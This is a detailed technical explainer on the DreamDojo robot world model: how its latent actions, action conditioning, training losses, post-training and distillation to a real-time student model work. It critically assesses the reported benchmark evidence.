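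Ding and colleagues also tried to recover the wrist's movement from the vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, EgoLAM scored 0.53, and the others ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.43. One model, LAOM, scored 0.06 although its vectors were among the best for naming the type of action. Vectors that distinguish actions such as lifting and pouring can evidently still lack most of the information about how the wrist moved.

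DreamDojo's latent action model was not one of the eight, but Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*. They gave the encoder the same frame twice, which should produce a vector near zero. The vector was typically about half as long as an ordinary latent action. A small artificial camera shift gave about 0.55, hardly more than the 0.53 for identical frames. Much of the vector for identical frames may therefore be a constant offset, which the video generator could learn to treat as "no movement".

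Their other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that latent actions from different kinds of action in the same recording were more alike than those from the same kind of action in different recordings. The categories were coarse, such as "pour" and "open", and an arm may make similar movements in both. Even so, DreamDojo needs the opposite result, in which a shared action makes vectors more alike than a shared scene does.

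Wei and colleagues then retrained the encoder. They gave errors on hands and handled objects more weight than errors in the background, pulled together the vectors for the same kind of action, and pushed the vectors for identical frames towards zero. To measure the effect on the video generator, they tracked moving points in the generated and real videos and calculated the difference between their movements in pixels. After equal amounts of further training, the 2B model's error was 34.0 with the original latent actions and 19.6 with the corrected ones. The 14B model's error fell from 40.3 to 29.9, so a bigger video generator had not compensated for the flawed vectors.

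The improvement lasted through post-training on the AgiBot robot. The 2B model's error was 8.2 pixels, compared with 12.6 for Nvidia's released version, and its PSNR was 0.75 dB higher. That PSNR gain is larger than any in the DreamDojo comparison of pretraining methods, though it was measured on a different robot and different clips. Wei and colleagues also changed how the robot's commands enter the model, so the corrected vectors may not account for all of the improvement.

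Camera motion is useful information for a world model. When the person wearing the camera turns, the whole picture shifts, and a video generator with no information about the turn can only guess at it. But a vector that mixes the turn with the person's push on an object causes problems, because a robot's arm commands correspond only to the push. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) notes that head movement shifts the whole image, while handling an object changes a small part of it. An encoder could use this difference to store the two separately.

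### RynnWorld-Latent

*RynnWorld-Latent* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds a world model around that separation. Alibaba's DAMO Academy and partners in Hong Kong released the model in October 2026. Its encoder, RynnLAM, takes two frames that are four frames apart and outputs 608 numbers, 32 of them reserved for the camera.

In *RynnVLA-Latent*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained this encoder using existing software that estimates the depth of the scene, the camera's position and the shift of each part of the image. From these estimates, they calculated how things moved in three dimensions after subtracting the camera's own movement. One part of the latent action has to predict that remaining movement. If the wearer turns and the cup stays put, the correct prediction is roughly zero.

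Because the encoder needs only video, it can label recordings from any robot body. RynnWorld-Latent's pretraining used about 6,190 hours from 23 datasets: 3,846 hours of real robots, 1,126 hours of simulated robots and 1,219 hours of people. After post-training, Zhao and colleagues ran it on three of DreamDojo's GR-1 test sets:

| Test set | Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-lab Eval | DreamDojo-14B | 21.41 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
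| | RynnWorld-Latent | 21.42 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| EgoDex Eval | DreamDojo-14B | 20.53 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| | RynnWorld-Latent | 20.89 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| DreamDojo-HV Eval | DreamDojo-14B | 18.92 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| | RynnWorld-Latent | 19.22 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

RynnWorld-Latent is ahead on every measure, although its PSNR lead on In-lab Eval is negligible. It used about 1/37 as much human video, none of it from In-lab or DreamDojo-HV, the collections that two of these tests are modeled on. This casts some doubt on the idea that DreamDojo's scores depend on its huge collection of human video.

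This comparison doesn't prove that the better latent actions made the difference. Zhao and colleagues took DreamDojo's scores from the original paper, and their model also has a newer video generator, Cosmos3-Edge, and far more varied robot data. On their own two robots, leaving out the latent-action pretraining lowered PSNR by 0.54 and 0.65 dB. But leaving it out also removed the extra video, and they had no action-free version to separate the two effects.

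Zhao and colleagues also used the vectors to turn human video into robot video. They edited the first frame of a clip to replace the person's hands with a robot's, then had the model generate the rest using the original clip's latent actions. A separate program estimated the matching robot commands, producing roughly 800 hours of artificial demonstrations. A policy trained on these before its real demonstrations served a plate of steak in 21 of 35 trials, compared with 14 of 35 for the same policy without them. The policy with the artificial demonstrations also had more training overall, which may explain part of the improvement.

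## Turning a video generator into one that follows robot actions

Latent actions can stand in for motor commands in human video, but the standard version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 accepts neither as input. Gao and colleagues added an action input, changed how actions are represented, and modified the training loss.

### What the video generator provides

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 on about 200 million clips, the 4 percent that passed its filters. The clips show driving, people and natural scenes, and include robot recordings from collections such as AgiBot and DROID. So even the baseline in DreamDojo's tests, which skips the human video, starts from a model trained on a lot of human and robot movement. Nvidia also made a 2B version that takes robot actions as input. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos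 for Physical AI* (2026) describes how Nvidia later adapted Cosmos models to respond to actions in real time.

The tokenizer shrinks video by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width. The first video frame gets its own latent frame, and each later latent frame covers four video frames. Cosmos-Predict2.5 normally generates 93 video frames (24 latent frames), while DreamDojo works with 13 (four latent frames). At 640 by 480 pixels, each latent frame is a grid of 80 by 60 positions, which the main network groups into 1,200 two-by-two patches.

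Gao and colleagues name the tokenizer as WAN2.2, but this is probably a mistake. Nvidia's description of Cosmos-Predict2.5 names WAN2.1, and so does a bug report on the released code, *Bypassing the 24GB VRAM Wall for ActionVideo2WorldInference (Cosmos 2B + GR1)*, by the user prateek4robotics. The user's program ran out of memory in a file called wan2pt1.py, and another error message shows a 60 by 80 grid, which matches the eightfold compression. The version makes no difference to how DreamDojo handles actions, since both papers give the same compression in time.

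The main network is a transformer, with 32 blocks in the 2B model and 36 in the 14B model. It represents each patch as a list of 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 5,120 in the larger one. Every block processes the patches in three steps:

1. Self-attention lets each patch draw information from every other patch in the clip, including those in earlier and later latent frames.
2. Cross-attention lets each patch draw information from the text, which DreamDojo leaves empty.
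3. A feed-forward network processes each patch separately.

*DreamDojo-AgiBot-14B-Diffusers*, a converted copy of one of the released models, lists the same number of blocks and the same width, so Gao and colleagues evidently did not change the transformer's size.

The network also needs the noise level, because an almost clean clip requires different corrections from an almost random one. A small network turns the noise level into a vector $e$, the timestep embedding. This vector adjusts each step in every block:

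$$h \leftarrow h + g(e)\odot F\big(\gamma(e)\odot \text{norm}(h)+\delta(e)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers for one patch, and $F$ is the attention or feed-forward step. "Norm" brings the numbers into a standard range, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The embedding determines a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\delta$ and a gate $g$, and the gate controls how much the step changes the patch. This is called adaptive layer normalization, and DreamDojo also uses it for actions.

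### The flow matching loss

The flow matching loss is the average squared error when the network predicts $v=\epsilon-x$, the noise minus the clean clip, from the mixture $x_\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,c,\tau}\left\|u(x_\tau,\tau,c;\theta)-v\right\|^2$$

The network is $u$, its parameters are $\theta$, and the conditions, such as the starting frame and the actions, are $c$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over clips, noise, conditions and noise levels. The velocity $v$ is the rate at which the mixture changes as $\tau$ increases, not the speed of anything in the video.

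The choice of noise levels affects what the network learns. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so light noise doesn't hide much of the picture. Nvidia therefore shifted the training of Cosmos-Predict2.5 towards heavier noise, using

$$\tau_s=\frac{s\tau}{1+(s-1)\tau}$$

Setting $s=1$ leaves the noise level unchanged, while $s=5$ raises a noise level of 0.5 to 0.83. Nvidia raised $s$ from 1 to 5 as it moved to higher resolutions. When the videos still contained abrupt jumps, it drew 5 percent of training samples from the noisiest 2 percent of the range, and the jumps became much rarer.

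Heavy noise is especially useful for teaching a model to follow actions because it obscures the robot's arm, leaving the starting frame and the commands as the best evidence of where the arm goes. When the noise is light, the arm's outline is still visible in every frame, so the network can predict its position without using the commands.

The starting frame never gets noise. The program puts its clean latent frame at the beginning of the array and marks those patches as given. The training loss covers only the frames the network has to generate.

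### Adding an input without disturbing the model

Gao and colleagues pass the actions through a small network, the action MLP (multilayer perceptron), and add its output to the timestep embedding. This lets the actions influence the scale, shift and gate in every block.

An action MLP with random starting weights would add random numbers to that embedding and disturb a video generator that already works. Gao and colleagues therefore set the weights of the MLP's last layer to zero. The MLP then outputs zero for any action at first, so the first training step uses exactly the network Nvidia had already trained.

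The action MLP can still learn when its last layer starts at zero. The correction to that layer depends on its inputs and on the error at the output, and neither is generally zero. Once the last layer has moved away from zero, the earlier layers receive corrections too. Gao and colleagues found that starting at zero improved the physics in the videos, though they give no scores for it.

A limitation of adding actions to the timestep embedding is that every patch in a latent frame receives the same adjustment, whether it shows the robot's hand or the tablecloth. The network has to determine from the picture which patches the command should move.

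### Relative actions in chunks of four

Robot recordings normally give each command as an absolute pose, which is a target angle for every joint. The same movement then has different numbers depending on where the arm starts. Bending the elbow by two degrees might appear as a change from 40 to 42 in one recording and from 90 to 92 in another. A model trained on these numbers has to learn that both are the same movement.

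DreamDojo subtracts the pose at the start of each latent frame from the commands, so both examples become a command of 2. These relative commands fall within a narrower range than absolute ones, and different recordings share more of them, so the model has less to learn. They are also more similar to latent actions, which also describe changes.

The subtraction also removes the arm's position from the commands, so the model must infer it from the starting frame, which may not show an elbow that is behind a box or outside the picture. If the arm in a generated video drifts slightly too far left, the relative commands contain nothing the model could use to correct it. Gao and colleagues don't discuss this drawback.

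The other problem is timing, because the simplest design gives every latent frame the whole list of actions. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup during the first eight commands and pulls its hand back during the last four. The early latent frames also receive the commands for pulling back, which come too late to affect what those frames show. The network then has to learn from examples which commands affect which frames.

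DreamDojo instead groups the actions in fours, because each latent frame covers four video frames, and adds each group only to the latent frame it affects. This makes it much easier for the network to match commands to movements. However, information about a later action can still reach an earlier latent frame through the patches, because self-attention in the full model runs in both directions.

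### One clip from start to finish

Take a clip of 13 frames in which the robot's elbow starts at 40 degrees and bends by two degrees at every step. Its 12 actions form three chunks:

| Latent frame | Video frames | Absolute elbow commands | Relative elbow commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 42, 44, 46, 48 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 6 to 9 | 50, 52, 54, 56 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | 10 to 13 | 58, 60, 62, 64 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

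The elbow bends steadily, so the relative commands are the same in all three chunks. A real chunk contains relative commands for every joint. In pretraining on human video, a chunk instead contains four latent actions of 32 numbers each, or 128 in all.

To generate the clip, the program compresses the starting image into latent frame 1 and fills latent frames 2 to 4 with noise. The action MLP turns each chunk into a vector, which the program adds to the timestep embedding for the matching latent frame. The transformer then processes all 4,800 patches together, and the program removes a little noise from latent frames 2 to 4. After 35 of these steps, the tokenizer converts the latent frames into video.

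Each clip starts from a single image, which doesn't show whether a ball on the table is rolling. The commands describe only the arm's next movement, so the model has to guess the ball's speed again in each new clip. Several frames would show that motion, and Nvidia trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 to continue from either one frame or several.

### The temporal consistency loss

The flow matching loss adds up the error in each latent frame separately, so it doesn't depend on whether the errors in neighbouring frames agree. But for a robot simulator, a cup that grows and shrinks, or loses its handle halfway through a clip, is a bigger problem than one that is slightly too dark throughout.

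Gao and colleagues therefore added a second term. Let $z^i$ be the network's prediction for latent frame $i$, let $v^i$ be the correct value, and let $K$ be the number of latent frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left\|(z^{i+1}-z^i)-(v^{i+1}-v^i)\right\|^2\right]$$

For the 13-frame clip, $K$ is 4 and the sum has three terms. The full training objective is

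$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}}$$

If $d^i=z^i-v^i$ is the error at latent frame $i$, each term in the formula is $\|d^{i+1}-d^i\|^2$, which is zero when the error stays the same from one latent frame to the next.

Suppose one number has an error of 1 in two neighbouring latent frames. Its squared errors add up to 2, and the temporal term is 0. If the errors are 1 and −1, the squared errors still add up to 2, but the temporal term is $(-2)^2=4$. With the weight of 0.1, the total rises from 2 to 2.4. With the new term, the loss therefore penalizes flickering moderately more than a steady error of the same size.

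The term also encourages correct movement. The network's prediction implies an estimate of the clean clip, $\hat x^i=x_\tau^i-\tau z^i$, and the error in that estimate is $-\tau d^i$. If $d^i$ is the same across latent frames, the estimated change between them is correct even if each frame is a little off. Gao and colleagues report that the term helps the model learn to follow actions sooner, keeps objects more complete and reduces visual artifacts.

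### What each change contributes

To measure the changes, Gao and colleagues trained four versions of Cosmos-Predict2.5 on GR-1 recordings for 30,000 steps, without any human video. They tested them on GR-1 demonstrations held back from training (GR-1 Val) and on Counterfactual Eval, which includes misses and other unusual actions. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

| Version | GR-1 Val: PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Counterfactual Eval: PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
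|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 16.199 | 0.557 | 0.315 | 19.448 | 0.768 | 0.211 |
| Relative actions | 16.522 | 0.576 | 0.304 | 19.482 | 0.772 | 0.212 |
| Plus chunks of four | 17.626 | 0.620 | 0.267 | 20.783 | 0.790 | 0.193 |
| Plus temporal loss | 17.630 | 0.622 | 0.266 | 20.980 | 0.796 | 0.189 |

Chunking accounts for 77 percent of the total PSNR gain on the expert demonstrations and 85 percent on the counterfactual actions, where it lowers the squared error by about a quarter. Relative actions add 0.32 dB on expert demonstrations but hardly help on counterfactual ones.

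The temporal loss adds a negligible 0.004 dB on expert demonstrations and 0.20 dB, or about 4 percent less squared error, on counterfactual actions. Gao and colleagues conclude that it improves performance on both test sets, but their numbers support this only for Counterfactual Eval. Even there the gain is modest, and they report no repeated runs.

DreamDojo tests chunking only on top of relative actions, so some of the gain from chunking may depend on having both. The scores don't measure the effect of the action MLP's zero initialization.

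On Counterfactual Eval, the three changes together raise PSNR by 1.53 dB, while human video raises it by 0.44 dB in the final 2B model. DreamDojo's ability to follow unusual commands therefore seems to come more from how it receives actions than from its 44,000 hours of human footage.

Comparing the two experiments makes the contribution of the human video look even less certain. The last version in the table was trained without that video, yet it beats the final 2B model on all three measures, with a PSNR of 20.980 against 20.907. It also beats the baseline from the earlier comparison, which was trained without human video too and scored 20.472. That baseline had 5,000 fewer training steps, and other settings may have differed. Gao and colleagues don't explain this 0.51 dB gap, which is larger than the gain they attribute to human video on this test set.

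*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) compared DreamDojo with Cosmos-Predict2.5 after training on GR-1 recordings, with both models taking motor commands as input. The researchers used vision-language models, checked against human judgements, to assess whether the generated videos showed the robot completing its task. Both sizes of DreamDojo scored 92 percent, compared with 68 percent for the 2B Cosmos model and 54 percent for the 14B one. DreamDojo did worse on a separate generalization score, with 42.6 for both sizes, compared with 54.2 for the 2B Cosmos model and 71.2 for the 14B one.

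The task scores favor DreamDojo, but they can't isolate the effect of its design, because DreamDojo was also trained on the human video and the Cosmos models had only 6,000 steps of training on the robot. A high completion score also doesn't show that a model followed the commands, since a model that always showed success would get one too.

### The cost of pretraining

Gao and colleagues pretrained each model for 140,000 steps on 256 H100 chips. Every step used 1,024 clips of 13 frames, so each model trained on about 143 million clips.

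DreamDojo's training clips are short, which reduces the computation needed. Each has 4,800 patches, while the longest and highest-resolution clips used to train Cosmos-Predict2.5 have about 84,000. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per patch, so the 2B model needed about $8\times10^{21}$ operations and the 14B model seven times as many.

Nvidia reached about 36 percent of the chips' peak speed when it trained the 2B version of Cosmos-Predict2.5. At that rate, 256 chips would take about a day to train DreamDojo's 2B model and about a week to train the 14B one. The actual runs probably took longer, because the tokenizer and the latent action model also have to process the clips.

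The number of clips also gives a rough idea of how much of the human video the models used. If each clip covered 1.2 seconds, as the robot clips do, the total is about 48,000 hours. With the 1:2:10 sampling, about 37,000 of those hours came from DreamDojo-HV, less than its full length of 43,827 hours, while the 55 hours of In-lab footage were used about 67 times over. Longer training might therefore still get more out of DreamDojo-HV.

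## Adapting the model to a particular robot

After pretraining, DreamDojo responds to latent actions, but a developer can't use them to simulate a robot's next move, because the encoder computes a latent action from two consecutive frames, and the later frame is the one the world model is supposed to generate. The developer has only the current image and a list of motor commands.

The pretrained model can't interpret those commands until post-training teaches it to. A latent action has 32 numbers, while an AgiBot command has 22 in the setup of Wei and colleagues. The numbers also mean different things, so matching the lengths wouldn't be enough. Each entry in a robot's command always sets the same joint, whereas an entry in a latent action may reflect a mixture of hand and camera movement.

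### What post-training changes

Gao and colleagues reset the first layer of the action MLP, the small network that takes in the actions, and keep its later layers. They then train all the model's weights, including those of the transformer, on recordings of one robot, with real joint commands in place of latent actions.

Suppose pretraining has taught the transformer to show a hand rising whenever the MLP outputs a certain pattern. The new first layer then only has to learn which shoulder and elbow commands should produce that pattern. That should take far less robot data than learning from scratch what a rising hand looks like and what happens to a cup it is holding.

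For post-training, Gao and colleagues sample the robot's video at roughly 10 frames per second and cut it into 13-frame clips, as in pretraining. By default, post-training runs for 50,000 steps of 512 clips each on 128 H100 chips. That comes to 25.6 million clips, 18 percent as many as in pretraining. At the chip efficiency Nvidia reached with Cosmos-Predict2.5, post-training would take about nine hours for the 2B model and two to three days for the 14B model.

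Each robot needs its own post-trained version. Most of the tests use the GR-1, the fruit-packing task uses AgiBot, and the live remote-control demonstration uses the G1. The paper mentions the fourth robot, YAM, only as one of the robots whose video helped train the latent action model.

Jim Fan, quoted by The Decoder, describes the two stages as separating "how the world looks and behaves" from "how this particular robot actuates". This describes the aim well, but nothing in the procedure enforces the separation. Post-training can change every weight, so it can also change what the model learned about cups and shoelaces from human video.

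### One action vector for every robot

Robots have different numbers of joints, so each would normally need an input layer of a different size. The released code avoids this by using a shared vector of 384 numbers. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), which adapts DreamDojo to three other robots, reports that the code writes a robot's commands into a fixed slot of this vector.

The first layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, and each slot has its own columns in that matrix. If the program leaves the other slots at zero, the result for the G1 is

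$$Wa+b=W_{\text{G1}}\,a_{\text{G1}}+b$$

Here $a$ is the full vector, $a_{\text{G1}}$ is the part that holds the G1's commands, $W_{\text{G1}}$ contains the matching columns, and $b$ is a constant that all robots share. In effect, each robot has its own first layer except for $b$, although the input is always the same size.

The slots also make it easier to continue someone else's training. A developer with new G1 recordings can put the commands in the same slots Nvidia used and keep the weights already trained on them. If a robot has no slot of its own, the developer has to reuse another robot's, and the model must learn what the new commands mean.

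### What "zero-shot" means here

Gao and colleagues describe DreamDojo as the first world model of its kind with zero-shot generalization to unseen objects and new environments. Here, "zero-shot" means that the robot's recordings contain no examples of the test object or place, whereas the term usually means that a model has no training examples at all of what it handles. DreamDojo still needs recordings of the robot, and it can't simulate an unfamiliar robot from a description of its joints. Gao and colleagues are clearer on their project page, where they promise strong generalization "after post-training".

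Since the test objects match ones in the human video, it would be more exact to say that DreamDojo can simulate a robot handling objects that only people handle in its training videos. That is still useful, because a company could record its robot in one laboratory and then simulate it with household objects the robot has never encountered.

The evidence on objects comes mainly from image-similarity scores, which human video improved slightly. For new places, Gao and colleagues relied on human judgement.

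### The volunteers' verdict

Twelve volunteers compared videos from DreamDojo and Cosmos-Predict2.5 on 50 samples with edited backgrounds. Gao and colleagues had post-trained all the models for 30,000 steps, so Cosmos-Predict2.5 had also learned to take the robot's commands and lacked only the pretraining on human video.

A web page showed volunteers two generated videos, in random order, next to a reference video. To judge physics, they checked whether objects persisted, kept their shape and moved only when touched. To judge action following, they focused on the robot's pose and could declare a tie. The reference was presumably the original recording with its real background, since no recording of the edited scene exists.

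| Comparison | Preferred for physics | Preferred for action following |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B over Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 62.50% | 63.45% |
| DreamDojo-14B over Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 73.50% | 72.55% |
| DreamDojo-14B over DreamDojo-2B | 72.50% | 65.53% |

The final 2B model had no advantage over the baseline in SSIM or LPIPS on the filmed tests, but people preferred its physics in five out of eight comparisons. This supports the idea that human video improves the small part of the picture where the hand meets the object, which whole-image scores barely measure.

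Fifty samples is a small number, though. If the volunteers tended to agree about each one, the study has little more than 50 independent judgements, and the margin of error on 62.5 percent is about 13 points, a range that includes an even split. If everyone judged every sample and all the judgements were independent, the margin would be about 4 points. The real margin is somewhere between the two. The 14B model's lead over the baseline is larger than the margin of error in either case.

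But some of that lead probably comes from size. The 14B model beat DreamDojo-2B on physics almost as often as it beat the baseline, even though both DreamDojo models were trained on the human video. Gao and colleagues don't give the baseline's size in this comparison. If it was the 2B version of Cosmos, we can't tell how much of the 14B model's lead comes from human video and how much from having seven times as many parameters.

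The edited backgrounds are a reasonable test of whether a model still works when the robot is outside its usual laboratory. A model that had learned to associate a particular grey table with particular movements might blur the hand or make the object disappear, and volunteers would notice. They could still judge the robot's pose, because changing the background doesn't change where the arm should go.

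The robot in these samples handles the same object with the same movements as in the original recording, but in a real kitchen the counter might be higher, and a shelf might block the elbow. An editor can add a shelf to the first frame, but there is no recording of what the arm does when it reaches the shelf. The editor also imitated backgrounds typical of the human footage, which gives DreamDojo an advantage over a baseline that never trained on that footage. The study is decent evidence that DreamDojo copes with unfamiliar scenery, but it offers very little evidence about contact with unfamiliar surroundings.

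### Adaptations by other people

Since Nvidia released the weights, other developers have trained DreamDojo further on their own data. One of them published *DreamDojo 2B G1 + SONIC (Continued Post-training)*, a version of the 2B G1 model trained further on 258 episodes from a Unitree G1. Each command contains 43 joint angles, which the developer placed in the vector's existing G1 slot.

The developer reports that the model adapted within about 1,000 steps and could then generate a coherent video of the robot kneeling at a box, a scene outside its previous training distribution. SSIM reached 0.72 on 13-frame clips. That isn't especially high, since DreamDojo scores about 0.75 to 0.79 on GR-1 videos nearly four times as long. However, a kneeling robot's camera moves a lot, and the two datasets aren't comparable. The result is an encouraging sign that the model learns quickly, but it also suggests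 that Nvidia's G1 version didn't generalize to this movement without further training.

*Learning What Actions Change* is a harder test because it uses different robots. It starts from the GR-1 version of the 2B model and trains it on a Franka arm, the two-armed ALOHA-2 and a simulated UR5e arm, with 5 hours of data for the Franka and ALOHA-2 settings and about 10 hours for the UR5e. To get varied data, the researchers let a policy play with objects, added smooth random noise to its commands, and kept the failed grasps and collisions.

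They then ran policies in the adapted model and on the actual robot (or, for the UR5e, in the original simulator), and calculated the correlation between the two sets of success rates. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The "added loss" in the table penalizes a model when the random noise affects its videos differently from the recorded ones.

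| Model | Franka | ALOHA-2 | UR5e (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.236 | 0.399 | 0.310 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.425 | 0.298 | 0.091 |
| DreamDojo | 0.468 | 0.325 | 0.451 |
| DreamDojo with added loss | 0.790 | 0.490 | 0.686 |

With ordinary training, DreamDojo has the highest correlation on two of the three robots, but none of its correlations is high enough to make it reliable for choosing between similar policies. The correlations are also imprecise, since each robot had only four policy checkpoints and two tasks. On ALOHA-2, DreamDojo's videos are much closer to the real ones than Ctrl-World's, with a PSNR of 24.20 compared with 20.32, yet its correlation is lower. From a few hours of recordings, the model evidently learns what a new robot looks like sooner than it learns which grasps will fail. Training on the same recordings with the added loss improved all three correlations,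 so a shortage of data wasn't the only problem.

The amount of further training varies widely. The G1 developer's latest checkpoint is from iteration 70,000, although the model had adapted long before that. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained DreamDojo for 40,000 updates on simulated tasks before comparing it with other models. Wei and colleagues matched Nvidia's 14B AgiBot version on motion error after about 3,000 updates and on PSNR after about 4,000, using about 300 hours of AgiBot data and the same batch size as Nvidia.

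They did this partly by leaving the model's action input unchanged. A small network, called a bridge, converts AgiBot's 22 numbers into a 32-number latent action, so the video generator receives the same kind of input as in pretraining. They trained the bridge on 10,560 examples and then froze it. That count excludes 3,000 earlier updates that corrected the latent actions and adjusted the video generator to them. They also compare against Nvidia's version only at 50,000 steps, and that version may have been nearly as good much earlier. The saving depends on Nvidia's model needing all 50,000 steps, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

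Another experiment by Wei and colleagues raises doubts about how much the human video matters for a familiar robot. They adapted LTX-2.3, a general video generator with 22 billion parameters, using 3.8 million clips with latent actions and then 1.6 million robot clips. DreamDojo used 143 million and 25.6 million. On AgiBot recordings held back from training, the adapted LTX-2.3 had a slightly higher PSNR than DreamDojo-14B, at 20.38 against 20.01. Its average motion error was slightly worse, at 11.75 pixels against 11.11, but its median error was better. LTX-2.3 is a bigger model and used the corrected latent actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. The experiment also didn't test unfamiliar objects, where the human video should help most.

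### How much pretrained knowledge survives

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied in depth how to retain pretrained knowledge during post-training. This gap is important because the case for collecting 44,000 hours of human video depends on the model retaining what it learned from that video after it has been adapted to a robot.

Post-training could make the model forget some of what it learned earlier, because a neural network that trains for a long time on narrow data often gets worse at whatever the data leaves out. The 25.6 million clips in a full post-training run total about 8,500 hours, so with a 300-hour dataset the model would see each recording about 28 times on average. If the robot never touches a shoelace, none of that training would reinforce the model's ability to predict how one bends.

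Some knowledge from human video survives post-training. Gao and colleagues tracked PSNR on unfamiliar objects throughout, and the model pretrained with latent actions reached a higher level than the one without pretraining. If human video had only provided a head start, the model without pretraining should have caught up, but after 25,000 steps it was still 0.34 dB behind on In-lab Eval and 0.39 dB behind on EgoDex Eval. They call the pretrained model's level "much higher", which is generous for gaps of that size.

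These scores don't measure how much the model forgot while adapting to the robot. A gain of 0.39 dB could be nearly all the benefit that human video can give a robot, or what remains of a much larger benefit. The low generalization score that Yang and colleagues measured for DreamDojo is consistent with forgetting, especially since their Cosmos models scored higher after only 6,000 training steps on the robot. However, the models also differed in other ways.

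Researchers could help to settle this with a fairly small experiment, saving the model every few thousand steps and testing each version on familiar and unfamiliar objects. If scores kept rising on familiar objects but fell on unfamiliar ones, post-training would be erasing useful knowledge, and stopping earlier would give a better simulator. Gao and colleagues suggest trying other fine-tuning methods, including low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Mixing some human video into post-training might also work, since the model would keep training on objects the robot has never touched.

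## Making the model fast enough to run in real time

After post-training, DreamDojo responds to a robot's commands, but the robot videos run at about ten frames per second and the full 2B model generates only 2.72 on one H100 chip. This is fast enough for tests that can run overnight but much too slow for live teleoperation or planning during a task, so Gao and colleagues distil the model into a faster one.

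### Why the full model can't stream

Each of the 35 denoising steps runs the whole network over all 4,800 patches of a clip. Self-attention works in both directions, so the first new frame depends on the final one, and all the new frames finish together. At 2.72 frames per second, a batch of 12 frames takes about 4.4 seconds. The model also needs all 12 commands before it can start, so a person steering the robot would have to choose 1.2 seconds of movement in advance, then wait 4.4 seconds to see the result.

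Fewer denoising steps would shorten the wait, but the frames would still arrive in batches of 12. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self Forcing* that real-time video needs low latency as well as a high frame rate. They developed their method to generate video from text, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to robots.

The fast model (the student) has the same architecture as the full model (the teacher) and starts with a copy of its weights. It uses four denoising steps, and its attention covers a window of 12 video frames, excluding later frames. It generates one latent frame (four video frames) at a time. At its measured speed, this takes about 0.37 seconds.

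Using only earlier frames also saves computation. In the teacher, every frame affects every other frame, so the network has to process them all again at each step. In a backward-looking model, a finished frame never changes, so the program can store the numbers that later frames need from it in a key-value cache. When the cache is full, the program drops the oldest entry. In a test with ten-second videos, Huang and colleagues reached 16.1 frames per second this way, compared with 4.6 when they recomputed the cache each time the window moved.

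To generate 12 video frames, DreamDojo's teacher makes 35 passes over 4,800 patches, which works out to 14,000 patches per frame. The student makes four passes over 1,200 patches to generate four frames, or 1,200 patches per frame. That rises to 1,500 if it makes an extra pass to store each finished frame, as in Self Forcing. The student therefore processes at least nine times fewer patches per frame, but it is only four times as fast, probably because other work, such as converting latent frames into video, takes up much of its time.

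### Warming up on the teacher's videos

The copied weights come from a model that took 35 small steps and could look ahead, so they need retraining for four big steps without looking ahead. Gao and colleagues first use the teacher to generate 10,000 examples, each of which records the path from pure noise to a finished clip. The student receives a noisy clip $x_\tau$ from somewhere along the path and has to predict the finished clip $x_0$:

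$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{warmup}}=\mathbb{E}\left\|G_{\text{student}}(x_\tau,\tau)-x_0\right\|^2$$

Squared error normally causes blur when many clips fit the same noisy input, because the model learns to predict their average. Here the teacher's path from noise to video follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which has no randomness after the initial noise, so each noisy clip leads to only one finished clip. The student therefore has much less to average over. It still can't match the teacher exactly, because the teacher's early frames depend partly on later frames that the student can't use.

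The warm-up lasts 10,000 iterations with batches of 256, so the student sees each example about 256 times. Throughout, it works from earlier frames made by the teacher, a method called teacher forcing. In use, the student has to continue from its own frames. If it makes a cup slightly too wide, the next frame starts from a cup unlike any in the warm-up, and the error can grow. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

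### The distribution matching loss

In the second stage, the student generates each new latent frame from its own earlier ones, which may be slightly wrong. A recording only shows what happened after real frames. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) points out that this makes the ordinary denoising loss hard to use, since the loss needs the correct continuation of the model's own prediction.

A distribution matching loss doesn't need one. It compares the range of clips the student generates with the range the teacher would generate. Gao and colleagues write it as

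$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=D_{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

They can't compute this directly, but they can estimate a gradient, which is all that training needs:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{real}}(x_\tau,\tau)-s_{\text{fake}}(x_\tau,\tau)\big)\frac{dG_{\text{student}}}{d\theta}\right]$$

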